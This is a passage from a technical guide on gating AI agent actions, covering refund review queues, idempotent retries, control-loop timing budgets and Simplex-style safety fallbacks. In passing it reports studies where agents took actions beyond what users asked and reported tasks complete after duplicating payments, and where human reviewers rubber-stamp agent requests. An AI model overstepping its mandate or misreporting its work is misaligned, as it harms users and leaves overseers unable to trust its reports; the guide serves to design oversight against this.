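| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 37% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 61% |
| 12 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

If the agent makes 100 proposals an hour, raising the share of deferrals from 10 to 11 per cent doubles the mean delay to one hour. An engineer who tightens a constraint should therefore estimate how many more cases it will defer. A second reviewer working at the same speed would cut the one-hour delay to about six minutes.

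Every deferral needs a deadline and a default. If nobody has decided by the deadline, the gate should refuse the refund. If it approved by default, a long enough queue would let refunds through without review. Even after a reviewer approves it, the refund must still pass the full check.

### Whether reviewers notice a bad proposal

Deferral also assumes that reviewers read each case, and recent evidence suggests that many don't. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. The company also gave coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one of the normal requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

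Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company published the study to explain why it was making that check the default, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The testers weren't risking their own code, and people may be more careful with real projects. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do scrutinize some decisions more closely.

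Code reviewers show a similar trend over several months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, and the median time before a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation but don't claim to have proved it. The agents may have improved, and better code would also need fewer comments.

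Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They answered only 11 requests on average, but blocked 40 per cent of the excessive actions.

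The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it was asked about. Yan recruited some people for this group only, after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. It still suggests that rules help little if they leave most decisions for later.

Uninformative approval requests are another problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect of the command clear (some reports had both problems). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in released products show only a raw command on a single line. The shop's reviewers should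 instead see the amount, the order, the card, the reason for the deferral, the evidence, and whether the shop could get the money back.

All these studies are about coding or simulated errands, so the percentages may differ at a refund desk. The shop can measure its own reviewers, but it should not rely on the delay alone, because a reviewer who stops reading and clears 60 cases an hour instead of 12 cuts the one-hour delay to just over a minute. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting seriously flawed proposals, which the system blocks whatever the reviewer decides.

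*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies fixed rules first so that fewer cases reach a person. "Deny" rules block dangerous actions, "allow" rules release low-risk ones, and the rest go to a person.

### When the gate is unavailable

If the gate or its register stops working, the shop has three main options:

| Policy | Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | Valid refunds stop | Customers, and the staff who handle their complaints |
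| Allow a listed set of low-risk actions | Some of these actions will be wrong | The shop for small refunds; customers if an action exposes their data |
| Send every proposal to staff | Long queues and hurried decisions | Reviewers, and customers who wait |

Yan built a separate prototype that takes the third option when the model that classifies its actions fails. That option works for a short interruption or a small number of actions. In the larger shop, 100 proposals an hour would reach a reviewer who can handle 12, so 176 would be waiting after two hours.

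The second option depends on a good list. Claude Code's automatic check skips a fixed list of tools that change nothing, such as those for reading files and searching text. Users' own lists can be much broader: Anthropic found that many users had let the agent run any Python program, which is practically the same as allowing any command. The list should therefore specify effects as well as tool names.

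A small budget for refunds could also be on the list. The shop could lower the gate's daily limit to 900 euros and give the other 100 to a simple backup program, which pays refunds of up to 20 euros while the gate is down. The total would stay within 1,000 euros, although some of the 100 might go to orders the shop had already refunded. The backup program, not the agent, must check that the gate is down. An attacker who crashed the gate could then steal at most 100 euros a day.

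Running several copies of the gate protects against a broken machine, but not against a faulty policy that reaches every copy. On 12 June 2025, Google's Service Control, which checks quotas and policies, crashed around the world. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy change contained blank fields, and Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. Engineers had installed the faulty code region by region, but the code didn't run until a policy change triggered it. Google also said that a switch for enabling the feature gradually would have exposed the fault before release, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. The shop should try new rules on one copy of its gate first and keep the last working version.

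### Repeating a request safely after a lost reply

Suppose the gate has allowed a refund of 150 euros and sent the request, but no reply arrives. As after a crash, the register can't show whether the payment went through, and the payment service may still be processing it. Sending the request again could refund the customer twice, but giving up could leave them without the refund.

The best solution is a request identifier, also called an idempotency key:

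1. The gate creates an identifier when it writes the prepared entry in the register, for example "refund-4813".
2. It sends the identifier with the request.
3. The payment service stores the identifier together with the result.
4. If no reply arrives, the gate sends the same request again with the same identifier.
5. If the service has already paid, it returns the stored result. If the first request never arrived, it pays now.

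The service must also recognize a first request that is still in progress, so that only one of the two takes effect.

An identifier protects the shop only as long as the service stores it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) sets a default of 24 hours. After that, the service would treat a repeated request as new, so the gate must not resend it automatically.

The identifier must also stay the same for every attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the identifier from the agent, the type of action, the content and a time interval. With one-hour intervals, a request at 13:59 and its repeat at 14:01 would get different identifiers, and the shop could pay twice. Using the register's entry number as the identifier avoids this.

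Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents deal with lost replies in 25,930 runs with six simulated services. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the strongest models repeated it in just 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked first. When the first request was still in progress, they caused a duplicate in 56 per cent. The same thing could happen with a refund:

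| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The first request leaves the shop |
| 14:00:30 | No reply has arrived |
| 14:00:40 | A query finds no refund |
| 14:00:45 | The shop sends a second request, and the service pays it |
| 14:01:30 | The service finishes the first request and pays again |

Li proves that checking alone can't prevent an action from being carried out twice. Until a delayed request takes effect, every query returns the same answer as it would if the request had been lost. A program that eventually resends a lost request will therefore also resend one that is delayed long enough, and both copies can take effect.

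Waiting before the check works if the service guarantees a maximum processing time. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting for 120 seconds gave the correct result in 99 per cent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting for an hour worked in only 84 per cent.

Identifiers were more effective. When every service accepted them, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. None of the 432 late repeats that reused the original identifier caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no identifier at first or changed it when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1". The gate should therefore create the identifier itself. The shop should also turn off its software's automatic retries for services that don't accept identifiers, because these retries cut Li's success rate from 72 to 50 per cent. These figures show how agents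 react to lost replies, not how often real services lose them.

If the payment company doesn't support identifiers, the gate has to reconcile its register with the company's records. It searches for a refund on the order and acts on the result:

- If the refund is there, the gate marks the entry as committed.
- If the company confirms that it rejected the request and will not pay it later, the gate marks the entry as refused.
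- If there is no record, the entry stays unknown. The gate checks again after the company's maximum processing time, if there is one, and then against the next statement.

A person should contact the company about entries that remain unknown. Zhu and colleagues also treat "unknown" and a handover to a person as legitimate results. In their tests, agents advised by a planning program reached a provably complete result in 30 of 58 cases, versus 9 of 58 for agents with only the evidence. But the planner had a full list of possible outcomes and delays, which the shop wouldn't have.

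Meanwhile, the customer should be told that the refund is still being processed. That message should be based on the register, because the agent's own report may be wrong. Li's agents reported that the task was complete in 90 per cent of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

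## Meeting the timing limits of a control loop

A customer can wait for a reviewer, but the driverless vehicle needs a new command many times a second. Its software runs in a control loop. Sensors measure the vehicle's speed and the road ahead, a program compares these readings with the plan and calculates a command, and the motor drive or the brakes carry it out. The sensors then measure the vehicle's response, and the loop repeats. At 50 commands a second, each round lasts 20 milliseconds. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in that time.

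A gate between the program and the motor drive delays every command. The delay also varies, because a busy computer takes longer over the same check. By the time a command takes effect, the sensor readings behind it are older and the vehicle is closer to whatever they showed. The stopping constraint needs a term for this. If τ is the total delay, v the speed and a the deceleration under braking, the vehicle needs

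vτ + v² / (2a)

metres of clear road. When the vehicle stops from 15 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds raises this distance from 18.75 to 20.25 metres. If only 20 metres were clear, a gate that ignored the delay would release a command that it should block.

### How delay makes a loop unstable

Delay can also destabilize the control loop, even if every command meets its constraints. Suppose the vehicle is slightly too slow and the controller adds power. If the speed reading is late, the controller keeps adding power after the vehicle has reached the right speed, then brakes for too long to correct the excess. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare textbook chapter *Stability*, the loop is unstable if the overcorrection is larger than the original error. The swings in speed then grow until something limits them, such as the motor's maximum power.

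Engineers express the distance from this point as an angle. Think of the error as a wave with a frequency of ω radians per second, where a full cycle is 2π radians, or 360 degrees. A delay of τ seconds makes the correction lag behind by

φ = ωτ × 180/π degrees.

With enough lag, the correction adds to the error instead of cancelling it. The frequency that matters is the crossover frequency, which is roughly that of the fastest errors the controller still corrects strongly. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can take at that frequency before it becomes unstable. For a loop with a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second and a phase margin of 45 degrees:

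| Added delay | Lag | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 3° | 42° |
| 20 ms | 11° | 34° |
| 100 ms | 57° | None; the loop is unstable |

The longest delay this loop can tolerate is its phase margin in radians divided by its crossover frequency, or 0.785 rad / 10 rad/s ≈ 79 milliseconds. Delays in different parts of a loop add up, as the online control text *Delay and delay margin* notes, so the sensor, the network and the gate together can add at most 79 milliseconds.

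A more aggressive controller tolerates less delay. In one of the text's examples, a tenfold increase in gain (how strongly the controller reacts to an error) cuts the tolerable delay from 3.49 to about 0.30 seconds. An engineer who adds a gate to a finely tuned loop may therefore have to lower the gain, and the vehicle will then follow its planned speed less closely.

### Drawing up a time budget

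A time budget lists every delay between the sensor and the actuator, which is the part that moves the machine. An invented budget for the vehicle might be:

| Step | Typical (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor takes a reading and sends it | 5 | 8 |
| The reading waits for the next round | 10 | 20 |
| The planning software calculates a command | 6 | 10 |
| The gate checks it | 0.1 | 5 |
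| The command travels to the motor drive | 1 | 2 |
| The motor drive begins to respond | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 32.1 | 60 |

The wait in the second row is easy to overlook. A sensor that runs on its own clock may deliver a reading just after a round starts, and the reading then waits almost a full period.

At 10 radians per second, the typical total delay reduces phase margin by 18 degrees, and the worst-case total reduces it by 34. The engineer should design for the worst case, because the vehicle has to stay under control in slow rounds too. It makes sense to add up the worst cases because an overloaded computer can slow the planning software and the gate at the same moment, even though separate delays rarely peak together.

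*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives a timing budget for stopping a robot when someone crosses a light beam. Detection takes 11 milliseconds, the input circuit 4 to 10, the safety controller 15 to 40, and reception on the robot 5 to 20. The wireless link normally takes 30 to 39 milliseconds, but the budget allows for up to 192. The total before the robot's mechanical stop is 65 to 120 milliseconds in normal operation, and up to 273 with the longest allowed wireless delay. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 18 centimetres in 120 milliseconds and 41 centimetres in 273.

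The same budget marks each figure as specified by the manufacturer, configured by the engineer or measured. This is worth copying, because a measured value can differ from the one on the data sheet.

A published delay is useful for a timing budget only if it is clear where the measurement starts and ends. *GARV* (2026), a method for checking robot plans, has a checker that takes an average of 0.54 to 0.69 milliseconds per call, excluding the language-model calls and plan preparation. *Edge-Based QoS-Aware Adaptive Task Placement* (2026) records the time at four points in each cycle: image capture, the output of the perception software, the command, and the actuator's acknowledgement. To isolate the overhead of monitoring, *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) uses a rule that always passes and a robot task that only computes Fibonacci numbers.

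A check that is fast on average can still sometimes be slow. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, timed a check on a wheeled robot with a 50-millisecond control period. Over 81,749 decisions, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, about 150 times as long. Even the slowest decision used less than a tenth of the period. However, the test covered only 68 minutes of driving, and the slowest time measured in a test is not a guaranteed maximum. Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

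Other programs on the same computer can also disturb the timing. *Compute Regeneration through Re-Productization* (2026), about a service robot built from retired chips, cites an older record in which AI software raised the 99th percentile of timing deviation from 0.24 to 49.93 milliseconds. The raw data are missing, and new runs did not reproduce the effect reliably. In the robot's fastest power mode, the deviation with AI software running was between 0.14 and 38.5 times the deviation without it. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, but a single measurement on an idle computer is a poor basis for a timing budget. An engineer can reduce the risk by giving the gate its own processor.

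### When a deadline passes

If a round ends without an approved command, the motor drive still has to do something. The engineer has three choices:

| Response | Where it works | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last approved command | Gaps of a few rounds | The command may no longer be safe |
| Send a default, such as zero | Machines that are safe without power | The default may be wrong for the situation |
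| Hand over to a fallback controller | Longer gaps | The fallback controller must be ready immediately |

*Robust performance for switched systems with constrained switching* (2024) calls the first two the hold and zero strategies. The zero strategy needs care in a vehicle because its effect depends on which command is set to zero. A speed command of zero means a full stop, zero power lets the vehicle roll, and zero brake pressure releases the brakes, possibly in the middle of an emergency stop.

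Holding is safer if the gate allows for it in advance. If the motor drive may repeat a command for up to three rounds, the gate adds 60 milliseconds to τ when it checks the stopping constraint. At 15 metres per second, this requires another 90 centimetres of clear road. An approved command is then still safe if the next three fail to arrive.

Control engineers describe tolerable misses with a "weakly hard" limit, which allows at most k missed deadlines in any n consecutive rounds. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) combines such a limit with the hold strategy. A loop can often tolerate scattered misses, but frequent or consecutive ones can make the machine uncontrollable. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) notes that allowing a few misses can sometimes improve control.

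Counting consecutive misses is not always enough to predict stability. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) explains that some earlier results for lost commands don't apply to commands that arrive late. The vehicle's engineers can make late commands count as lost by labeling each command with its round number and having the motor drive discard old ones.

The watchdog timer, which detects a missed deadline, belongs in the motor drive because a crashed gate can't send a signal that it is late.

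### Checks that take seconds

In Zheng and colleagues' live test, two model checks took a median of about six seconds, or 300 rounds of the vehicle's control loop. By the delay formula, a loop with a 45-degree margin could tolerate that delay only if its crossover frequency were 0.13 radians per second or less. A full cycle at that frequency takes 48 seconds, which is too slow to keep any vehicle in its lane.

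Running hundreds of checks in parallel would give the gate an answer every 20 milliseconds, but each answer would still be about the road as it was six seconds earlier. Even a model that answered in 100 milliseconds would make the loop in the first table unstable. A model's response time can also vary with the length of its answer, which makes it hard to guarantee a maximum response time.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI-controlled robots, reports that some model-based monitors can intervene only about once a second, which limits their use against fast collisions. One lighter method detects unfamiliar situations in under 100 milliseconds.

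### Slow checks on plans, fast checks on commands

The practical answer is to separate the checks by speed. Slow checks decide where the vehicle may go and under what limits, and a fast check compares each command with those limits:

| What the check covers | How often | Suitable checker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route | At the start and after a change | A language model or a person | Avoid the street with the market |
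| The next section of road | Every few seconds | Planning software with maps and traffic data | The next 150 metres, at most 10 metres per second, for 12 seconds |
| One command | Every 20 milliseconds | A few comparisons in fixed code | The vehicle can stop within the clear road and the permitted section |

The slow checks must output their results as numbers. A model may take seconds to detect that children are leaving a school, but once it has lowered the speed limit to 5 metres per second, the fast gate can enforce that limit in microseconds. The gate never waits for the model. If the next permission is late, the current one expires and the vehicle slows down.

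*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) measured such an arrangement. On the robot's own computer, the slow layer took a median of 590 milliseconds to rank possible actions, while a separate safety check took 14. Moving the slow layer to a nearby server cut its median to 165 milliseconds, but 0.4 per cent of decisions timed out, and the robot then fell back on its own computer. The safety check stayed on the robot, so a network failure could not delay it. The 14-millisecond check would still be too slow for the invented vehicle, whose planning software can need 10 of the 20 milliseconds in each round.

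A check can also run while the robot is already moving. The monitor in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) takes 27 milliseconds to run, but it runs in parallel with the robot arm's current action, so the controller waits only 0.008 milliseconds. It missed no deadline in 500 steps of 100 milliseconds each, but that is less than a minute of operation, too short to rule out a miss every 20 seconds or so. The arrangement saves time by letting the action start before the check finishes, which gives up the gate's main property. This suits actions that the robot can correct partway through.

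Jäger and colleagues did most of the computation before deployment. They used a laptop to calculate, in about 100 minutes, the positions and headings from which a trusted controller could bring the robot back to its path. While the robot was driving, the check only had to predict the robot's position and look up whether it was still in that region.

The difficult part was choosing how far ahead to predict. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while the researchers injected steering faults. In an idealized simulation, predicting one 50-millisecond round ahead was enough. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray by up to 11.44 metres. With 10 rounds, the robot still exceeded the limit three times. Only 15 rounds, or 750 milliseconds, kept it within the limit in every test, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to physical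 effects missing from their model, and list wheel slip and actuator delay among those to add. A check can therefore meet every deadline and still intervene too late. However, predicting further ahead makes the trusted controller take over more often than necessary.

### How trains use expiring permissions

The European Train Control System divides the work in much the same way. A radio block centre beside the line tracks the trains and sends each one a movement authority. The EU railway agency's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (ERA, 2023) defines this as permission to run to a specific location. Equipment on the train predicts how quickly the train can brake and compares its speed with what the authority allows. If necessary, it takes control from the driver by cutting the power or applying the brakes. The centre doesn't have to check each movement of the driver's controls.

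UNISIG's *Performance Requirements for Interoperability* (2023) sets time limits for this equipment, each with a defined start and end. A train must begin issuing a brake command within 1 second of receiving a complete emergency message by radio. The limit excludes the message's time in the network and the train's stopping time. At 300 kilometres per hour, the train covers 83 metres in that second, so the railway has to allow for that distance.

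A movement authority can shrink when the centre revokes it or when the timer on one of its sections expires, after which the train may no longer use that section. Europe's Rail's *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by Signaller action* (2026) describes how a signaller shortens an authority by hand when the system can't detect a danger itself. An interim document, Europe's Rail's *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026), covers restrictions over a whole area.

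Revocation works only if the message arrives, so the train also reacts when it has gone too long without a safe message from the centre. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* defines the maximum time allowed. According to the ERTMS Users Group's *RBC/RBC handovers* (2024), a guideline from a railway users' organization, the train compares its own time with the time stamp of the last consistent message and can respond by braking. This protects the train even if the radio has failed completely.

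The guideline also shows how to choose the length of a permission. Before some changes of radio centre, it recommends a permission that extends past the border by at least the distance covered at top speed during the permitted silence, plus enough to keep the driver from starting to brake. The vehicle's engineers can do a similar calculation. If a slow check takes up to 6 seconds, the vehicle covers 90 metres while it waits and needs about 20 more to stop. It should request the next section while it still has at least 110 metres of permitted road. With less, it would brake before every section even when nothing was wrong. Much longer permissions would let it drive for longer on outdated information.

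### Clock errors and conflicting sensors

An expiry time is reliable only if the clocks agree. Suppose a crossing is reserved for the vehicle until 14:00:10 and for a tram after that. At 15 metres per second, the vehicle needs 2.5 seconds to stop, plus 0.06 seconds for its control loop's delay. If its clock may differ from the crossing's by 0.1 seconds, it must start braking by 14:00:07.34 unless it will clear the crossing in time.

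Clock errors can also make old sensor readings seem fresh. If a sensor's clock is 50 milliseconds ahead of the gate's, a reading that is 70 milliseconds old appears to be 20 milliseconds old. The gate should add the largest possible clock difference to the apparent age of every reading. It should also measure intervals with a clock that never jumps backwards when someone corrects the time. *Edge-Based QoS-Aware Adaptive Task Placement* calls clock agreement to within a millisecond vital for measuring one-way delays, because a round trip on its network took only 1 to 2 milliseconds.

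The gate must then correct each reading for its age and accuracy. If a sensor measured 40 metres of clear road, with an error of up to 1 metre, and the vehicle has travelled 3 metres in the 0.2 seconds since, it may have only 40 − 3 − 1 = 36 metres left, and less if the obstacle is approaching.

Trains keep track of their position in a similar way. UNISIG allows an error of 5 metres plus 5 per cent of the distance measured from a reference point on the track. After 1,000 metres, the front of the train could be 55 metres ahead of or behind its estimated position, so the equipment calculates both extremes as well as the estimate. The vehicle's gate should use the extreme nearest the obstacle when it checks for a possible collision.

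Two sensors can disagree because they took their readings at different times. At 15 metres per second, two correct readings of a stationary obstacle taken 100 milliseconds apart differ by 1.5 metres, so the gate should first adjust them to the same moment. If a radar still gives 18 metres and a camera 40, their average of 29 would pass the stopping constraint, even though the obstacle may be only 18 metres away. The gate should use 18 unless there is good evidence that the radar is faulty, although this will sometimes cause unnecessary braking.

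Smoothing the readings reduces such false alarms but can hide real changes. When Jäger and colleagues estimated the path's curvature from 5 points on either side, the estimate was accurate at sharp bends, but noise caused unnecessary interventions. With 30 points, noise had less effect, but the estimate could be too low at a sharp bend. They used 30 on the real robot.

### Several controllers and one motor drive

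The planning software may share the motor drive with a parking assistant, a remote operator and an emergency braking system. If each had its own gate, the vehicle could lurch between accelerating and braking even though every command had passed its check. All commands should therefore go through one gate at the motor drive.

For speed, that gate can apply the lowest of the current limits. ERA similarly defines a train's "most restrictive speed profile" as the lowest speed across all the profiles that apply. Steering has no equivalent rule. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, either command may be safe, but their average leads straight into the obstacle. Only one controller can therefore be in charge of steering at a time. The register can store that controller's identity and a number that increases at each handover, so the gate can reject a delayed command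 from the previous controller.

Handovers can also leave a vehicle without proper supervision, as railways have found. A train changes to a new radio centre when the furthest point its front could have reached passes the border. If the train stops just short of the border, the new centre may already be in charge but have no authority over the track the train is on. The ERTMS Users Group reported in June 2024 that there was no agreed solution. For part of the handover, neither centre supervises trains that can maintain only one radio connection.

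There is another gap after the change, when the rear of the train may still be in the old area. The train then accepts only a disconnect order from the old centre, so that centre can't send it an emergency stop. The vehicle's gate should avoid this by accepting a stop command from the previous controller until the handover is complete.

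## Providing a safe fallback when withholding a command is dangerous

A commit gate on a moving vehicle can't just block a command, because repeating the last one or cutting the power can also be dangerous. At 20 metres per second, an obstacle 35 metres ahead is less than two seconds away. The gate therefore needs a safe command ready in every round, and it decides whether to send that or the proposed command.

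### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for this decision is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article. It has three parts:

- The *advanced controller* does the job well but is too complex for anyone to verify fully. In the vehicle, this is the planning software.
- The *fallback controller* is simple and trusted. It may do no more than brake in a straight line.
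- The *switching rule* decides in every round which of the two controls the machine.

Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* explain Sha's argument for a simple fallback, which assumes a fixed budget of development effort. Suppose a program of complexity C, developed with effort E, works correctly with probability e^(−C/E). A company could put all its effort into one version, or split it equally among three and take a majority vote. With C = 1 and E = 10, the single version works 90.5 per cent of the time. Each of the three works 74.1 per cent of the time, and their majority vote is right 83.3 per cent of the time. Voting is more reliable only if the single version would work at least about 96 per cent of the time, assuming the three versions fail independently. The formula is only a model, but it shows why Sha prefers to spend effort on a small, reliable core.

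Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates a safe fallback with sorting. A fast, unverified sorting program can be used safely if a second program checks that its output is in order and a slow, verified program takes over when the check fails or time runs out.

A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. The gate instead checks whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after the command. If there is any doubt, the gate rejects the command. Otherwise it lets the command through, even if it is a poor one.

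Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

### States from which the fallback can recover

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, starting there, can keep the machine in recoverable states. Every recoverable state is admissible, but the reverse isn't true. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, 5 metres from a wall, is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything yet, but the state isn't recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

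Suppose the vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and 0.1 seconds pass between the decision to brake and the brakes taking hold. To stop from 20 metres per second, it needs

20 × 0.1 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 2 + 33.3 = 35.3 metres.

The gate must act before the gap falls below this distance. If it acts later, the vehicle hits the obstacle at a speed that rises quickly with the delay:

| Gap when the gate acts | Distance left for braking | Speed at the obstacle |
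|---|---|---|
| 35.3 m | 33.3 m | 0 |
| 34.3 m | 32.3 m | 3.5 m/s |
| 30 m | 28 m | 8 m/s |
| 20 m | 18 m | 13.6 m/s |

The switching rule also needs a margin for the time between checks. The vehicle covers 0.4 metres in each 20-millisecond round. At a gap of 35.5 metres it could still stop, but after another round at the same speed the gap would be 35.1 metres, which is too short. The gate should therefore switch once the gap is below 35.7 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general rule of shrinking the recoverable region by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a round. A command to accelerate needs a larger margin, because each extra metre per second of speed adds about 3.5 metres to the stopping distance.

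Most machines have more to consider than a gap and a speed, and Foo describes Sha's method for them. The engineer writes the machine's state as a vector x and looks for a Lyapunov function, V(x) = xᵀPx, that decreases whenever the fallback controller is in charge. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 then form an ellipsoid that the machine can't leave under the fallback. Standard software can choose the matrix P to give the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the constraints. Some recoverable states will lie outside this ellipsoid, so the gate will sometimes switch earlier than necessary. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues look for the region with barrier certificates, a different kind of safety proof, for machines that combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode.

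If the fallback is itself too complex for this analysis, the gate can check the fallback's plans while the machine runs. In this version of Simplex, the gate tests a complete sequence of future commands and stores it if it is safe. If the next test fails or takes too long, the gate uses the stored sequence. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that these runtime checks can replace an advance proof of the fallback. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. The runtime checks require more computation in each round.

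The fallback and the switching rule must also keep running when other software fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design covers only faults in the advanced controller. If the advanced controller, the switching rule and the fallback all share an operating system, a crash of that system stops the fallback too. Sha proposes building the fallback into a configurable chip, where operating system faults can't affect it.

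### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the proposed command completely. A control barrier function lets the gate correct the command instead. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. It starts with a safety function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. For the vehicle, h can be the spare distance,

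h = d − vτ − v² / (2a),

where d is the gap, v the speed, τ the delay and a the deceleration under full braking. The gate allows only commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. If there is plenty of spare distance, it may shrink quickly. As it approaches zero it must shrink more slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A machine that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

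Let u be the vehicle's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. If the obstacle is stationary, the gap shrinks at speed v, so

ḣ = −v − u(τ + v/a),

and the inequality becomes

u ≤ (αh − v) / (τ + v/a).

At 20 metres per second the denominator is 0.1 + 20/6, or 3.43 seconds. Suppose α is 1 per second and the planning software proposes to hold the speed (u = 0):

| Gap | Spare distance h | Highest permitted u | Command sent |
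|---|---|---|---|
| 75.3 m | 40 m | 5.8 m/s² | Hold the speed |
| 55.3 m | 20 m | 0 | Hold the speed |
| 45.3 m | 10 m | −2.9 m/s² | Brake gently |
| 35.3 m | 0 | −5.8 m/s² | Brake almost fully |

Under Simplex, the same vehicle would keep its speed until the gap was 35.7 metres and then brake as hard as it could. The barrier function makes it slow down earlier and more gently. A higher α delays the intervention; with α = 2, the vehicle could hold its speed until the gap was 45.3 metres. This example assumes acceleration changes instantly and accounts for the delay only through the distance vτ, so a real design would need a fuller model.

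The speed has to be part of h. If h were just d, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't contain u, so the inequality would give the same result for braking and accelerating.

For a single quantity, the gate just sends the lower of the proposed value and the limit. When a command includes steering as well as braking, the gate solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

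Here u_p is the proposed command and u is the one the gate sends, so the solution is the closest command to u_p that satisfies the safety condition. This is a quadratic program, which a computer can often solve within one cycle of a control loop. The program can also include limits on the brakes and steering as further conditions.

### Altering a command or refusing it

An altered command is smoother for the passengers and often preserves most of the plan, but it can defeat the purpose of the original. For example, if the gate halves a vehicle's acceleration while it is overtaking, the vehicle may spend much longer in the opposite lane. Because the planning software did not propose the altered command, it should receive a copy, and the register should store both versions.

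Altering a command makes less sense for the shop. If the gate reduced a refund from 180 euros to 150, the payment would no longer match its approval, so the gate should refuse the command and let the agent or a person decide on a new amount.

A machine can also get stuck. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind a pillar. The gate removes the forward part of each command and nothing moves the robot sideways, so it stays in front of the pillar indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines these unwanted stopping points and cases where the machine circles endlessly. Every command in these cases is safe, so the planner has to detect the lack of progress and choose another route.

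Jäger and colleagues preferred Simplex for computers with little processing power. They mention that filters of this kind can switch on and off rapidly, that designs which blend two controllers are hard to certify, and that computing the reachable states during operation takes too long. A complete switch also makes accidents easier to investigate, because only one controller was active at any moment.

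### The aviation standard for run-time assurance

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, describes how to build it into unmanned aircraft. It is for "complex functions", meaning components that have not gone through accepted aerospace design checks, such as machine-learning software or parts made for cars. The standard surrounds the complex function with four trusted components:

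| Component | Task | Equivalent in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Input Manager | Checks data before the other components use it | Rejects impossible distance readings |
| Safety Monitor | Detects dangerous behaviour and selects a source of commands | Compares the gap with the stopping distance |
| RTA Switch | Passes on commands from the selected source only | Connects one controller to the motor drive |
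| Recovery Function | Supplies a safe command | Applies the brakes |

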